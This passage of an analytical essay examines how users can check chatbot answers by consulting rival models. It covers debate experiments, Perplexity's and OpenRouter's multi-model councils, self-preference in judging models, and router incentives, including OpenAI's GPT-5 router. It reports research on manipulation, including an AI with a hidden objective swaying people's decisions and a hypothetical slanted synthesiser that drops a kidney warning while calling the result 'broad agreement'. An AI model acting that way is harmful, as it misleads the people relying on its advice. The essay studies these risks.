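None of the advisers discussed so far had a side to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the situation of a user with a misaligned provider. In the study, 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true.

In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side the researchers had assigned it, whether or not that side was right. In others, two GPT-4o advisers argued for opposite sides, and the participant could question both. The first two rows of the table combine the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report.

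| Advice | Sessions | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right side | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong side | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers, on opposite sides | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Adding an opponent raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.70 when the first adviser argued for the wrong answer, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.70 when the first adviser argued for the right one. If the first adviser is right with probability q, a user's expected accuracy with that adviser alone is 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q), which falls below 0.70 when q is below about 0.70. By this estimate, an opponent helps her if the first adviser is wrong more than about 30% of the time.

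A good model may be more reliable than that on most questions, but not on those where its maker has a stake. The estimate also overstates the harm of consulting a rival, because a real rival can agree with a correct answer, whereas the debater on the wrong side had to argue against it.

The second adviser protected people most when they were unsure. Among participants who started with the right answer but had little confidence in it, 40.7 per cent changed to the wrong answer after hearing one adviser, compared with 11.8 per cent after hearing two. Sceptics gained less from the second adviser than people with mainstream views did, and their gain was not statistically significant.

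Both debaters were the same model, and one of them was always right. There is no guarantee that one of several rival companies' models will be right, since they can share a mistake or an interest. A more capable lone adviser may also do more harm than GPT-4o did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers that argued for an assigned side, and became less accurate as a result.

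People can't be expected to detect a bad adviser by themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed difficult questions with a language model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 48 per cent.

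A second model's disagreement might partly replace such feedback, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) likewise found, in a trial with 233 people, that an AI with a hidden objective could sway financial and emotional decisions, but participants had no rival adviser. No published experiment appears to have had people consult rival companies' chatbots while one of the companies had a commercial stake in the answer.

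### How many people compare, and what it costs

Many people use more than one chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots. *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, from the same survey, reports that 44 per cent of adults use ChatGPT, 24 per cent use Gemini and 17 per cent use Copilot. The shares for all seven chatbots add up to 116 per cent of adults, so the average chatbot user uses more than two.

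People who use two chatbots don't necessarily ask both the same question. The venture-capital firm a16z reported in March 2026 that roughly 20 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in a given week, but they may have used each for different tasks. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), 82.4 per cent of 170 respondents used at least two chatbots, but most respondents came from online technology forums and professional networks.

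The best available figure on consultation comes from a survey of 2,127 US adults by Clear Spark Digital, a marketing company. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of AI users check answers by asking a different AI tool, while 41 per cent ask the same tool a follow-up question and 72 per cent use Google. If these figures are roughly right, most users who check an answer don't ask a rival's model, so they add little to the competitive pressure that the theory relies on.

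The effort involved may explain part of this. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judging one claim took about 11 minutes on average. Users may also have to explain their situation to each model. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten regular users of several chatbots for four days. Four of them cross-checked important answers between models, and one pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT to start a debate. But four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model to avoid giving another one all the background.

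A user who reads the answers herself, rather than a council's summary, should spend the time on questions where a provider has something to gain and she has some independent way to judge the arguments. Writing down her own answer first, as the trivia teams did, also helps her tell whether the models gave her new evidence or only made her more confident.

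## What happens when another model combines the answers?

The user of a council depends on its synthesiser, because a rival model's objection helps her only if the synthesiser passes it on. Perplexity and OpenRouter both launched councils in 2026, and they divide the synthesiser's work differently.

### Perplexity's Model Council

Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced Model Council in February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan. The subscriber chooses three models, and each answers the question independently. According to Mint, a synthesiser model then compiles a table showing where the answers agree, where they differ and which points appear in only one. The technology news site CIOL gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the answering models. It also reports that the synthesiser resolves conflicts where possible and produces a single answer.

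A table with a place for disagreements makes them a little harder to omit. The synthesiser has much more freedom when it resolves conflicts. If one model calls a drug safe and another warns about its effects on the kidneys, the synthesiser can settle the matter itself or report the disagreement to the user. Neither Mint nor CIOL identifies the model that acts as synthesiser.

CIOL also suggests that users can move faster when the models converge. That advice is risky if the models share a blind spot, and riskier still if the user's only evidence of convergence is the synthesiser's report.

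### OpenRouter's Fusion

OpenRouter, the marketplace router, launched Fusion in June 2026. OpenRouter's *Fusion*, the product's documentation, describes a process with these steps:

1. The user sends a question to a model, called the *calling model* here. It can answer alone or call Fusion if the question seems to deserve several opinions. The user can also force it to call Fusion every time.
2. A panel of one to eight models answers in parallel. Each can search the web.
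3. A judging model reads all the answers and lists points of consensus, contradictions, points that only some models covered, insights from a single model, and blind spots.
4. The calling model receives this analysis together with the panel's full answers, and writes the reply.

The judge and the calling model share the synthesiser's job, and by default they are the same model. The default panel consists of the latest Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini Pro. If the user's calling model is Claude Opus, that model answers the question, compares its own answer with those from GPT and Gemini Pro, and writes the result.

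OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 weighted criteria, and an answer can lose points for errors, Thomas explains in the company's post *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times. All the models had the same web tools, and OpenRouter blocked the pages with the grading criteria after models came across them in searches.

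| Models that answered | Model that combined the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, run twice | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
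| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 58.8% |

The two scores that involve Fable 5 cover only 93 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven.

Combining Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 improved the score by 8.8 points over Opus alone, and combining two runs of Opus improved it by 6.7. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore available without consulting another company's model. The benchmark shows that synthesis improves research reports, but not that it protects anyone from a provider's slant, since two runs of Opus share whatever slant Opus has.

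The size of the gain also depends heavily on the set-up. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), in the version of the post from 29 May, reports a score of 63.8 per cent for the panel of three cheap models, 21.8 points above its best member. In the June results, the same panel was only 4.4 points above its best member, mainly because DeepSeek's solo score had risen from 40.6 to 60.3 per cent. In the May version, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also left the overall score almost unchanged, moving it from 66.0 to 65.9 per cent.

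### One model decides what the user reads

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's courtroom, the judge learns the truth because neither lawyer can withdraw what the other has revealed. A synthesiser, the model that combines the answers, can leave that information out. A user who reads only the combined answer therefore relies on a single adviser again, although a better-informed one. Providers may also compete differently, because each now has a reason to train a model whose answers synthesisers are likely to use.

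Users don't always know which model has this role. In June 2026 a Fusion user who had selected only open models, which anyone can download and run, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had acted as judge. OpenRouter replied that this was a bug.

Other users had similar experiences. In a Hacker News discussion started by tdchaitanya (2026), one participant had chosen Fusion's budget option and swapped one DeepSeek model for another. The logs included a $0.0118 call to Opus 4.8, although Opus was not among the selected models. A second participant had noticed the same thing. When a third suggested that Opus was the default judge, the first objected to paying for a model that OpenRouter hadn't disclosed beforehand.

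The amount of money was trivial, and nobody showed that Opus had slanted the answers. But someone who avoids a provider because she distrusts it would care a great deal if that provider's model judged the others, and these users found out only from the logs. OpenRouter tells customers to check their account's activity page to see which models ran.

### How judging models err

Another participant in that discussion had built a similar tool and concluded that asking one model to judge another's answer amounts to asking "how closely does this resemble the answer you would have given me". Research on using models as judges partly supports this.

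In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. A high self-ranking therefore counts as self-preference only if it is higher than the other models' average.

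All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The largest effect was 2.94 places, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that it placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by 0.97 places, and the smallest effect was 0.32, for a Qwen model. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was lower, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

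Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown on a subset of 200 questions. The judges were probably responding to style or to the kind of evidence an answer used. A model that considers drug A the better treatment may also recommend A and then rate other answers by whether they agree, so its opinion would count twice in a council.

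Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which ranking was right in any given case. Not all studies find that models favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but still ranked them above 94 per cent of the competing answers.

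A model can also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families choose between pairs of answers written by other models. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and allowing for this removed 61 per cent of the effect. A user who keeps the synthesiser off the panel should therefore also check that no panel member is closely related to it.

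The order of the answers had a larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the verdict reversed in 55.4 per cent of cases. A judge that chose at random would reverse only half its verdicts, so these judges were responding to position, usually preferring the first answer. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

In Ansari and colleagues' single-question test, doubling an answer's length was also associated with a rise of 1.31 places. Longer answers can be better because they cover more, but a provider that wanted synthesisers to favour its answers could also make its model write more.

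These studies asked models to pick winners, whereas a council's synthesiser writes a summary. Evidence on summaries suggests that minority opinions are at particular risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 people's opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries suppressed minority views even when they were similar in overall meaning. The problem may be smaller in a council, because leaving out one of three answers is a bigger omission than leaving out one opinion in a thousand, but the omitted answer may be the only one that contains a warning.

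### How disagreement becomes "broad agreement"

Suppose a doctor asks a council of three models about a patient, and the models come from the makers of drugs A, B and C. Each model recommends its maker's drug. All three agree that A works, but the models from B's and C's makers warn that it can damage the kidneys.

The synthesiser has room for only the most important points. With invented numbers, suppose it includes any point it rates above 0.50 for importance, and a mild slant raises its ratings of points in A's favour by 0.10 and lowers its ratings of points against A by 0.10.

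| Point | Models that make it | Importance without the slant | Importance with the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A works | 3 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Another drug would be better | 2 of 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Drug A can damage the kidneys | 2 of 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Drug A needs only one dose a day | 1 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A neutral synthesiser would report that A works, but that two of the three models recommend something else and warn about the kidneys. The slanted one would report broad agreement that A is effective and add that it needs only one dose a day. Everything in the slanted summary is true, so checking it for false statements would not reveal the slant.

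Unlike the drug makers' slants, the synthesiser's slant is not offset by a competing one. Even a small slant can remove a point from the combined answer by giving it slightly less importance. The phrase "broad agreement" is also harmful, because people give up their own answer more readily when they think the advisers are unanimous.

### Remedies and what they cost

The doctor could read the full answers, which the councils from Microsoft and Perplexity make available. This would reveal the omission in the example at once, but it takes the time that the council was meant to save, and it protects only people who do the reading. The trivia tournament gives some evidence that people can combine answers well themselves. Fusion sends the full answers to the calling model, so a user who wants them may have to ask for them.

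Choosing the synthesiser takes much less effort. The doctor could pick a model whose maker sells none of the drugs and that isn't closely related to any model on the panel. Fusion lets customers set the judge separately from the panel, but they also need to choose the calling model carefully, because it writes the reply. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version of the same design. Its operator chooses the panel and the judge and gets a record of which models took part, but running it requires technical skill. A neutral synthesiser removes the conflict of interest in the example, though it may still favour long answers or omit minority views.

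If three models take turns as synthesiser, the doctor still gets A's slant in full on a third of her questions. She would do better to have several models judge the same question. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers would shrink from 2.94 places to 0.98 if the user averaged its ranking with those of two outside judges, and to 0.37 with all eight judges. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families for this reason. Getting separate summaries from two models would also show the doctor where they disagree.

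Each additional synthesis takes time and money. Thomas says a Fusion call often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one, while a participant in the Hacker News discussion measured seven times the wait and four times the cost. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, a vendor's test on 21 computing tasks, found that fusion solved 14 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Fable 5 alone, and raised total spending by 36 per cent. Most of the added expense came from the synthesis rather than the extra models.

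A fixed voting rule removes the synthesiser's discretion. If each model must name one drug and a program counts the votes, the example ends in a three-way tie, and the doctor correctly sees that the models don't agree. Counting takes almost no computation, and anyone can check it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that, on one test with a small model, aggregating the answers directly gave 66.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.7 per cent when a central judge read them.

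But a vote works only for questions with short, comparable answers, and it discards the models' reasons, including the warning about the kidneys. The majority can also outvote a model that is right. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, gave competition mathematics problems to groups of three small models. At least one response was correct in 83.6 per cent of cases, but the majority vote was correct in only 72.2 per cent. For numerical answers, the equivalent rule is a simple average, which did poorly in Collina and colleagues' experiments with reworded prompts.

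Lee and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by having models choose between the candidate answers under fairer conditions. They showed each distinct answer once, however many models had given it, and rewrote all the reasoning in the same plain style. In 9 of 12 settings, the choosing model was at least as accurate with the uniform style as with the original wording. They then showed the choosing model its preferred answer once and the strongest competitor twice. It abandoned 59.8 per cent of its wrong choices and only 19.1 per cent of its right ones. This method helps to identify weak reasoning, but a model would probably hold on to a consistent slant as firmly as to a correct belief. The method also adds a rewriting model, which could introduce its own slant.

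Finally, the doctor could ask the synthesiser to list the disagreements without giving a verdict. Fusion's analysis already lists each contradiction with the position of every model involved. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement* likewise argues for handling conflicting opinions in a separate, explicit step instead of leaving them to a general summary. The doctor would have to weigh the arguments herself instead of getting a single recommendation, and the synthesiser could still leave a disagreement out. If she also asks it to quote each model's recommendation and main warning exactly, she can search the full answers for those quotations. That would expose an invented or distorted position in a few seconds, but she would have to read the answers to find a warning that the synthesiser never quoted.

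## How does a router choose a model, and whose interest does the rule serve?

A router usually runs only one model per question, which costs less than running several, as a council does. But it has to choose that model before any model has answered, so it relies on a prediction about the question. The choice also depends on how much weight the router's owner gives to cost.

### The basic rule

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe a rule with two parts. A predictor estimates each model's chance of answering the question correctly. A selector then picks the model with the highest score, where the score is

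(1 − λ) × estimated chance of success − λ × cost.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the router ignores cost, and at 1 it always picks the cheapest model.

Suppose a small model answers a type of question correctly 70 per cent of the time at $0.01 per answer, and a large model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time at $0.10. A correct answer is worth $1 to the user. At λ = 0.5, the router weighs a dollar of cost the same as a dollar of benefit, and the large model scores higher, 0.400 to 0.345. At λ = 0.7, the small model scores higher, 0.203 to 0.200. The choice switches at about λ = 0.69, where the router treats each dollar of cost as equal to $2.22 of the user's benefit. Whoever runs the router sets λ, and so can change which model it chooses without changing its predictions.

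A router can also penalize slow models. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two models with similar accuracy and cost on a test of tool use, and estimated that one took 32 seconds and the other 262. They knew of no routing method that explicitly balanced accuracy, cost and delay.

Users could set the weights instead. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) models a market in which users weigh price, delay and congestion, subtract the value they see in each model, and send their requests to the model with the lowest total. This rule serves users as long as they judge the models' value correctly. The paper's aim, however, is to help a provider find its most profitable price.

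### Cascades

A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and escalates to a more expensive one only if the first answer seems inadequate. An early example is FrugalGPT, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in 2023. RouteLLM, from 2024, is an early example of a router that learns from preference data, or records of which answers people preferred. Such a router favours whatever people like in an answer. The trivia players, for instance, liked explanations with quotation marks whether or not the explanations were correct.

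In the example, suppose the large model can answer everything the small one can, plus two-thirds of the rest. If the cascade always detects a wrong answer, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, as the large model does. It costs an average of $0.01 + 0.3 × $0.10 = $0.04 per question, although 30 per cent of questions have to wait for two models.

If the check overlooks half of the small model's mistakes, the success rate falls to 80 per cent and the average cost to 2.5 cents. The poor check saves the provider 1.5 cents per question and costs the user 10 cents, so a provider that looks only at its own costs has no reason to improve it.

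### How well routers predict

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. When cost was ignored, the five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of them finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on those. Even the best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which finds a correct answer whenever any of the models gives one.

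A perfect router's score also includes lucky guesses, but luck explains little of the gap. When the researchers asked each model every question ten times on one benchmark and used the majority of its results, about 93 per cent of the gap remained.

The routers had mostly learned which models are good overall, so they struggled with questions that only a few models could answer. They picked a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on these hard questions as on the others. Hard questions made up 8.5 to 43 per cent of each benchmark, but 53 to 81 per cent of the shortfall. Using thirteen times as much training data and larger, better-adapted language encoders raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

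The leading routing methods predict about equally well, so how heavily a router weighs cost probably matters more to the user than which method it uses. She also can't rely on a router to recognise when an unusual question needs an unusual model.

Routing can still save money. Li and colleagues let routers choose among 13 leading models from eight providers. The best router, Avengers-Pro, scored 4 per cent higher than GPT-5, the best single model, and could match GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7 per cent less. Several routers, including OpenRouter's commercial router, which chose from its own pool of models, did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. Avengers-Pro appears to come from some of the same researchers, and in Lu and colleagues' tests it was nearly tied with its rivals.

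### The same choice under a flat subscription

If the user in the example paid the cost of each answer, she would choose the large model, because it brings her $0.20 more in expected value for an extra $0.09. But most people who pay for a chatbot pay a fixed monthly fee. Under a fixed fee, the provider saves $0.09 by using the small model, while the user loses $0.20 in expected value. Even if the provider passed the whole saving on to her, it would not cover her loss.

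The large model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and costs $0.09 more, so it is worth the extra cost only if a correct answer is worth more than $0.45 to the user. Someone who wants a synonym for a birthday card would be no worse off with the small model, but a doctor asking about a dose could be much worse off. The router may not be able to detect from the question how much is at stake.

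Many questions are also easy enough for either model. Suppose the small model is as good as the large one on 80 questions out of 100. A router that sends only the other 20 to the large model spends $2.80 instead of $10, and nobody gets a worse answer. With the same budget, the provider could answer more than three times as many questions, which matters most to people who can't pay. The provider could pass the saving on to users through lower prices or higher usage limits, or it could keep the money.

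Finke and Casper's results suggest that cheap models may also be more biased toward their makers. An in-house router that sends more questions to these weaker models could therefore expose users to more of this bias, even if no one intended it.

### When the user can retry or leave

The $0.20 loss assumes that the user asks once and accepts the result. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyses a game in which she can try again or give up. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model that is slower, more expensive and more accurate. The game goes as follows:

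1. The provider decides which model to try first, and how likely it is to escalate from the standard model to the reasoning model after a failure.
2. The user, who knows this policy, decides whether to keep asking after a failure.
3. Each attempt costs the provider money and costs the user time. A success is worth a fixed amount to her. If she gives up, the provider loses an amount P, because she may cancel her subscription.

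The *misalignment gap* is the difference between what the user would get under the routing policy best for her and what she gets under the policy cheapest for the provider.

Suppose both models in the example are worth waiting for. The user keeps asking until she gets a correct answer, so she no longer loses $0.20. The provider chooses the small model because its cost per success is about $0.014 ($0.01 ÷ 0.7), compared with about $0.111 ($0.10 ÷ 0.9) for the large one.

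She compares the waiting time per success. If a wait costs her $0.02 with the small model and $0.05 with the large one, her totals are $0.029 and $0.056, so she also prefers the small model and the gap is zero. If the waits cost $0.09 and $0.10, her totals are $0.129 and $0.111, so she prefers the large model, but the gap is less than $0.02.

The gap is much larger when only the large model is worth the wait. Suppose the waits cost $0.75 and $0.80. An attempt with the small model then leaves her $0.05 worse off on average, while using the large model until she succeeds would leave her $0.11 better off. The provider still starts with the small model.

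If losing her would cost the provider less than about $0.05, it never escalates, and she leaves after one failure. If losing her would cost more, it escalates with a probability of 31 per cent after each failure, the lowest rate that keeps her from leaving. But at that rate she gains nothing by staying. She ends up $0.05 worse off in both cases, and the gap is $0.16. (The model takes her first attempt for granted. If she could foresee this result, she would do better not to ask.)

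The table gives all four possibilities for the example's costs and success rates.

| Worth the wait | User after a failure | Cheapest policy for the provider | Misalignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Asks again | Small model | Zero if the small model also means less waiting per success |
| Only the large model | Leaves unless escalation is likely enough | Small model, with as little escalation as possible | Always above zero |
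| Only the small model | Asks again unless escalation is too likely | Small model, if P is above $0.014 | Zero under that policy |
| Neither model | Leaves | Small model if P is below $0.45, otherwise the large one | Zero if she would choose the same model |

A P of $0.45 corresponds to a 2.25 per cent chance of losing one monthly payment of $20. Competition raises P because a user who already has an account with a rival can leave more easily, and a higher P can give the provider a reason to use the better model.

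When P is very low, the provider can gain by *throttling*, or deliberately slowing its models so that users give up sooner. In the example, this pays if P is below $0.014. At $0.005, throttling saves the provider about a quarter of a cent per task. A user whose waits had cost $0.02 would lose at least $0.97, nearly the whole value of the task.

For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, P exceeds $0.014 if an abandoned task raises the chance of losing a payment by more than 0.07 percentage points. Throttling is therefore more plausible for free users, although they can bring in advertising revenue. Mahmood suggests three protections: users who readily cancel, guarantees from providers, and the option to choose a model manually.

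These results depend on the user noticing when an answer is wrong. A doctor who receives a plausible but mistaken answer doesn't ask again, so she still bears the $0.20 loss. Mahmood also assumes that every retry has the same independent chance of success, but if the small model lacks a fact, asking it five times probably won't help.

### What happened to the GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with an in-house router that served a very large number of people. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained it on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when they switched models. After a user reached a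 usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead.

OpenAI argued in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users would no longer need to choose the "right" model for a task. The launch also let free users try a reasoning model for the first time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet*.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the hostile reaction a "product and trust crisis". Routing was only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also retired several older models on the same day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, identified the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paying users could select the reasoning model by hand from the start.

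Other complaints did concern the router. The Decoder reported that some users found it unreliable and that some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. That suspicion remains unproven. OpenAI's list of what the router considered doesn't include cost, but it also doesn't explain how the company weighed quality against cost when it designed the system.

OpenAI soon gave paying users more control. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported in the week after the launch that GPT-4o was back in the standard menu, with other older models available through a setting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date.

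In autumn 2025, OpenAI used the router not only to match difficulty to cost but also to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October, it redirected these conversations to an updated version of the fast model, which it said now handled them equally well and answered sooner. This applied even if the user had selected a different non-reasoning model. Such a rule may protect a vulnerable user, but it overrides their choice of model.

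On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers on its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put more emphasis on users' expectation that faster is better, and argued that OpenAI should have educated them instead of ending the automatic switching. Both explanations could be true. If most free users don't think a reasoning model is worth the wait, the cheaper model suits both them and OpenAI, and we can't tell from the decision alone which consideration mattered more. People with hard questions lost the most, unless they knew to ask for more reasoning.

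Paying users kept automatic switching longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that it became an option in the settings in March 2026, and that OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September, except for safety purposes. OpenAI had planned in 2025 to merge the fast and reasoning models into one, but it largely returned the choice between speed and reasoning to the user.

As of October 2026, the subscription determines the model in ordinary chats. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers get GPT-6 Sol, and free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. The most thorough option on the Pro plan uses GPT-6 Astra. Since August, free and Go users have had a Think button for harder questions. Assigning models by subscription is easier to understand than a router that decides question by question, and users who want more reasoning can ask for it. But free users can't choose the stronger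 model, even for the question that matters most to them.

Some choices are still automatic. Since April, ChatGPT has been able to give ready-made answers to common factual questions unless the user turns this feature off. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, some subscribers' default presets may offer GPT-6.1 Terra with medium reasoning instead of GPT-6.1 Sol with light reasoning. These subscribers can still pick a model from the list, but those who accept the preset leave the choice to OpenAI.

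A provider can also change what a setting does after a user has chosen it by hand. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for its Standard and Light settings, saying that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label.

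## When does an independent router become a gatekeeper?

An independent router trains none of the models it offers, so it has no model of its own to favour. The way it earns money can still lead it to prefer some companies' models over others. That preference does little harm while users can see what the router does and leave if they dislike it. The router becomes a *gatekeeper* when providers need it to reach users and users can't easily tell whether it chooses in their interest.

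OpenRouter, the marketplace router, is a good test case because it is large, publishes its fees and many of its rules, and has just changed owners.

### What OpenRouter earns from each choice

OpenRouter charges a 5.5 per cent fee on credit, so it earns more when customers' questions go to expensive models. In the earlier example, a small model cost $0.01 per answer and a large one $0.10, which makes the fee $0.00055 per answer for the small model and $0.0055 for the large one. OpenRouter collects the fee when customers buy credit, so it gains nothing at the moment it picks a model. But $100 of credit pays for 10,000 answers from the small model and only 1,000 from the large one, so a customer whose questions go to the large model has to buy credit ten times as often.

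A flat-subscription provider has the opposite temptation, because it saves money by using the small model. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 80 of them easy, the models cost $2.80 if only the hard questions go to the large model and $10 if all of them do. Sending everything to the large model therefore costs the user about $7.60 more, including OpenRouter's fee, for answers that are no better. OpenRouter receives only 40 cents of that.

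OpenRouter can earn more from its fee if developers route more calls through it, or if it sends the same calls to more expensive models. Marks (2026) overlooks the second possibility in *OpenRouter*, a company profile published by the research arm of the venture-capital firm Contrary, and argues that the fee aligns OpenRouter's incentives with its users'.

AI companies measure use in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026), written by OpenRouter's head of insights, reports that open models carry about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26 per cent of its customers' spending. By these figures, customers spend about 4.3 times as much per token on closed models as on open ones, and OpenRouter's fee rises in proportion.

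Customers who have their own account with a provider can use it through OpenRouter. They pay OpenRouter no fee on the first $25,000 of use each month and 5 per cent above that. Below the limit, OpenRouter earns nothing from either model in the example, so its fee gives it no reason to prefer one. It also gives a 1 per cent discount to customers who let it record their prompts and answers, so it evidently values that data.

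In January 2025 OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week, at an average price of $0.77 per million. By late September 2026 it processed 164 trillion a week at $0.14 per million. Volume grew about 330-fold, but spending grew only about 60-fold, to roughly $23 million a week. A 5.5 per cent fee on that is about $1.3 million a week. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60 per cent as developers move easier work to cheap models. As prices fall, a router that charges a percentage of spending needs more traffic or more expensive traffic to keep growing.

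### How the default rules have changed

OpenRouter chooses a host as well as a model, and its default rule for hosts used to favour low prices strongly. It weighted each host by the inverse square of its price, so anyone could work out the odds from the price list. If three reliable hosts charged $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, their weights were 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The cheapest was the first choice for about 73 per cent of requests and the most expensive for about 8 per cent.

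According to OpenRouter's *Provider routing*, the current rule compares what a good response would cost at each host, considering the price customers actually pay, speed, the wait before an answer starts, how often the host is full or fails, and whether it produces well-formed requests to outside tools. A fast host can charge more and still get the request. That probably suits most customers better than price alone, and they can still sort hosts by price, exclude some of them or set a maximum price. But a host's odds of getting a request now depend on OpenRouter's own measurements, so customers can no longer calculate them from public prices.

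The rule for choosing models has changed even more. In June 2026 an outside company, Not Diamond, supplied the Auto Router's decisions, as OpenRouter then explained to customers. In August, OpenRouter replaced this with a system of its own, which it described in *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*. The new system worked as follows:

1. A small program assigned the request to one of about 30 types of task, such as debugging code or answering a factual question.
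2. The router looked up which models OpenRouter's customers had spent most on for that type of task over the past seven days.
3. It kept only the models in the customer's chosen price band, which was the cheapest one by default.
4. It sent the request to the model with the largest share, with others in reserve.

Ranking by spending gives expensive models an advantage. Suppose customers send 60 of 100 similar requests to a model that costs $0.01 per answer and 40 to one that costs $0.02. The first is more popular, but customers spend $0.80 on the second and $0.60 on the first, so the second ranks higher. The price bands limited this effect because a model competed only with others at similar prices.

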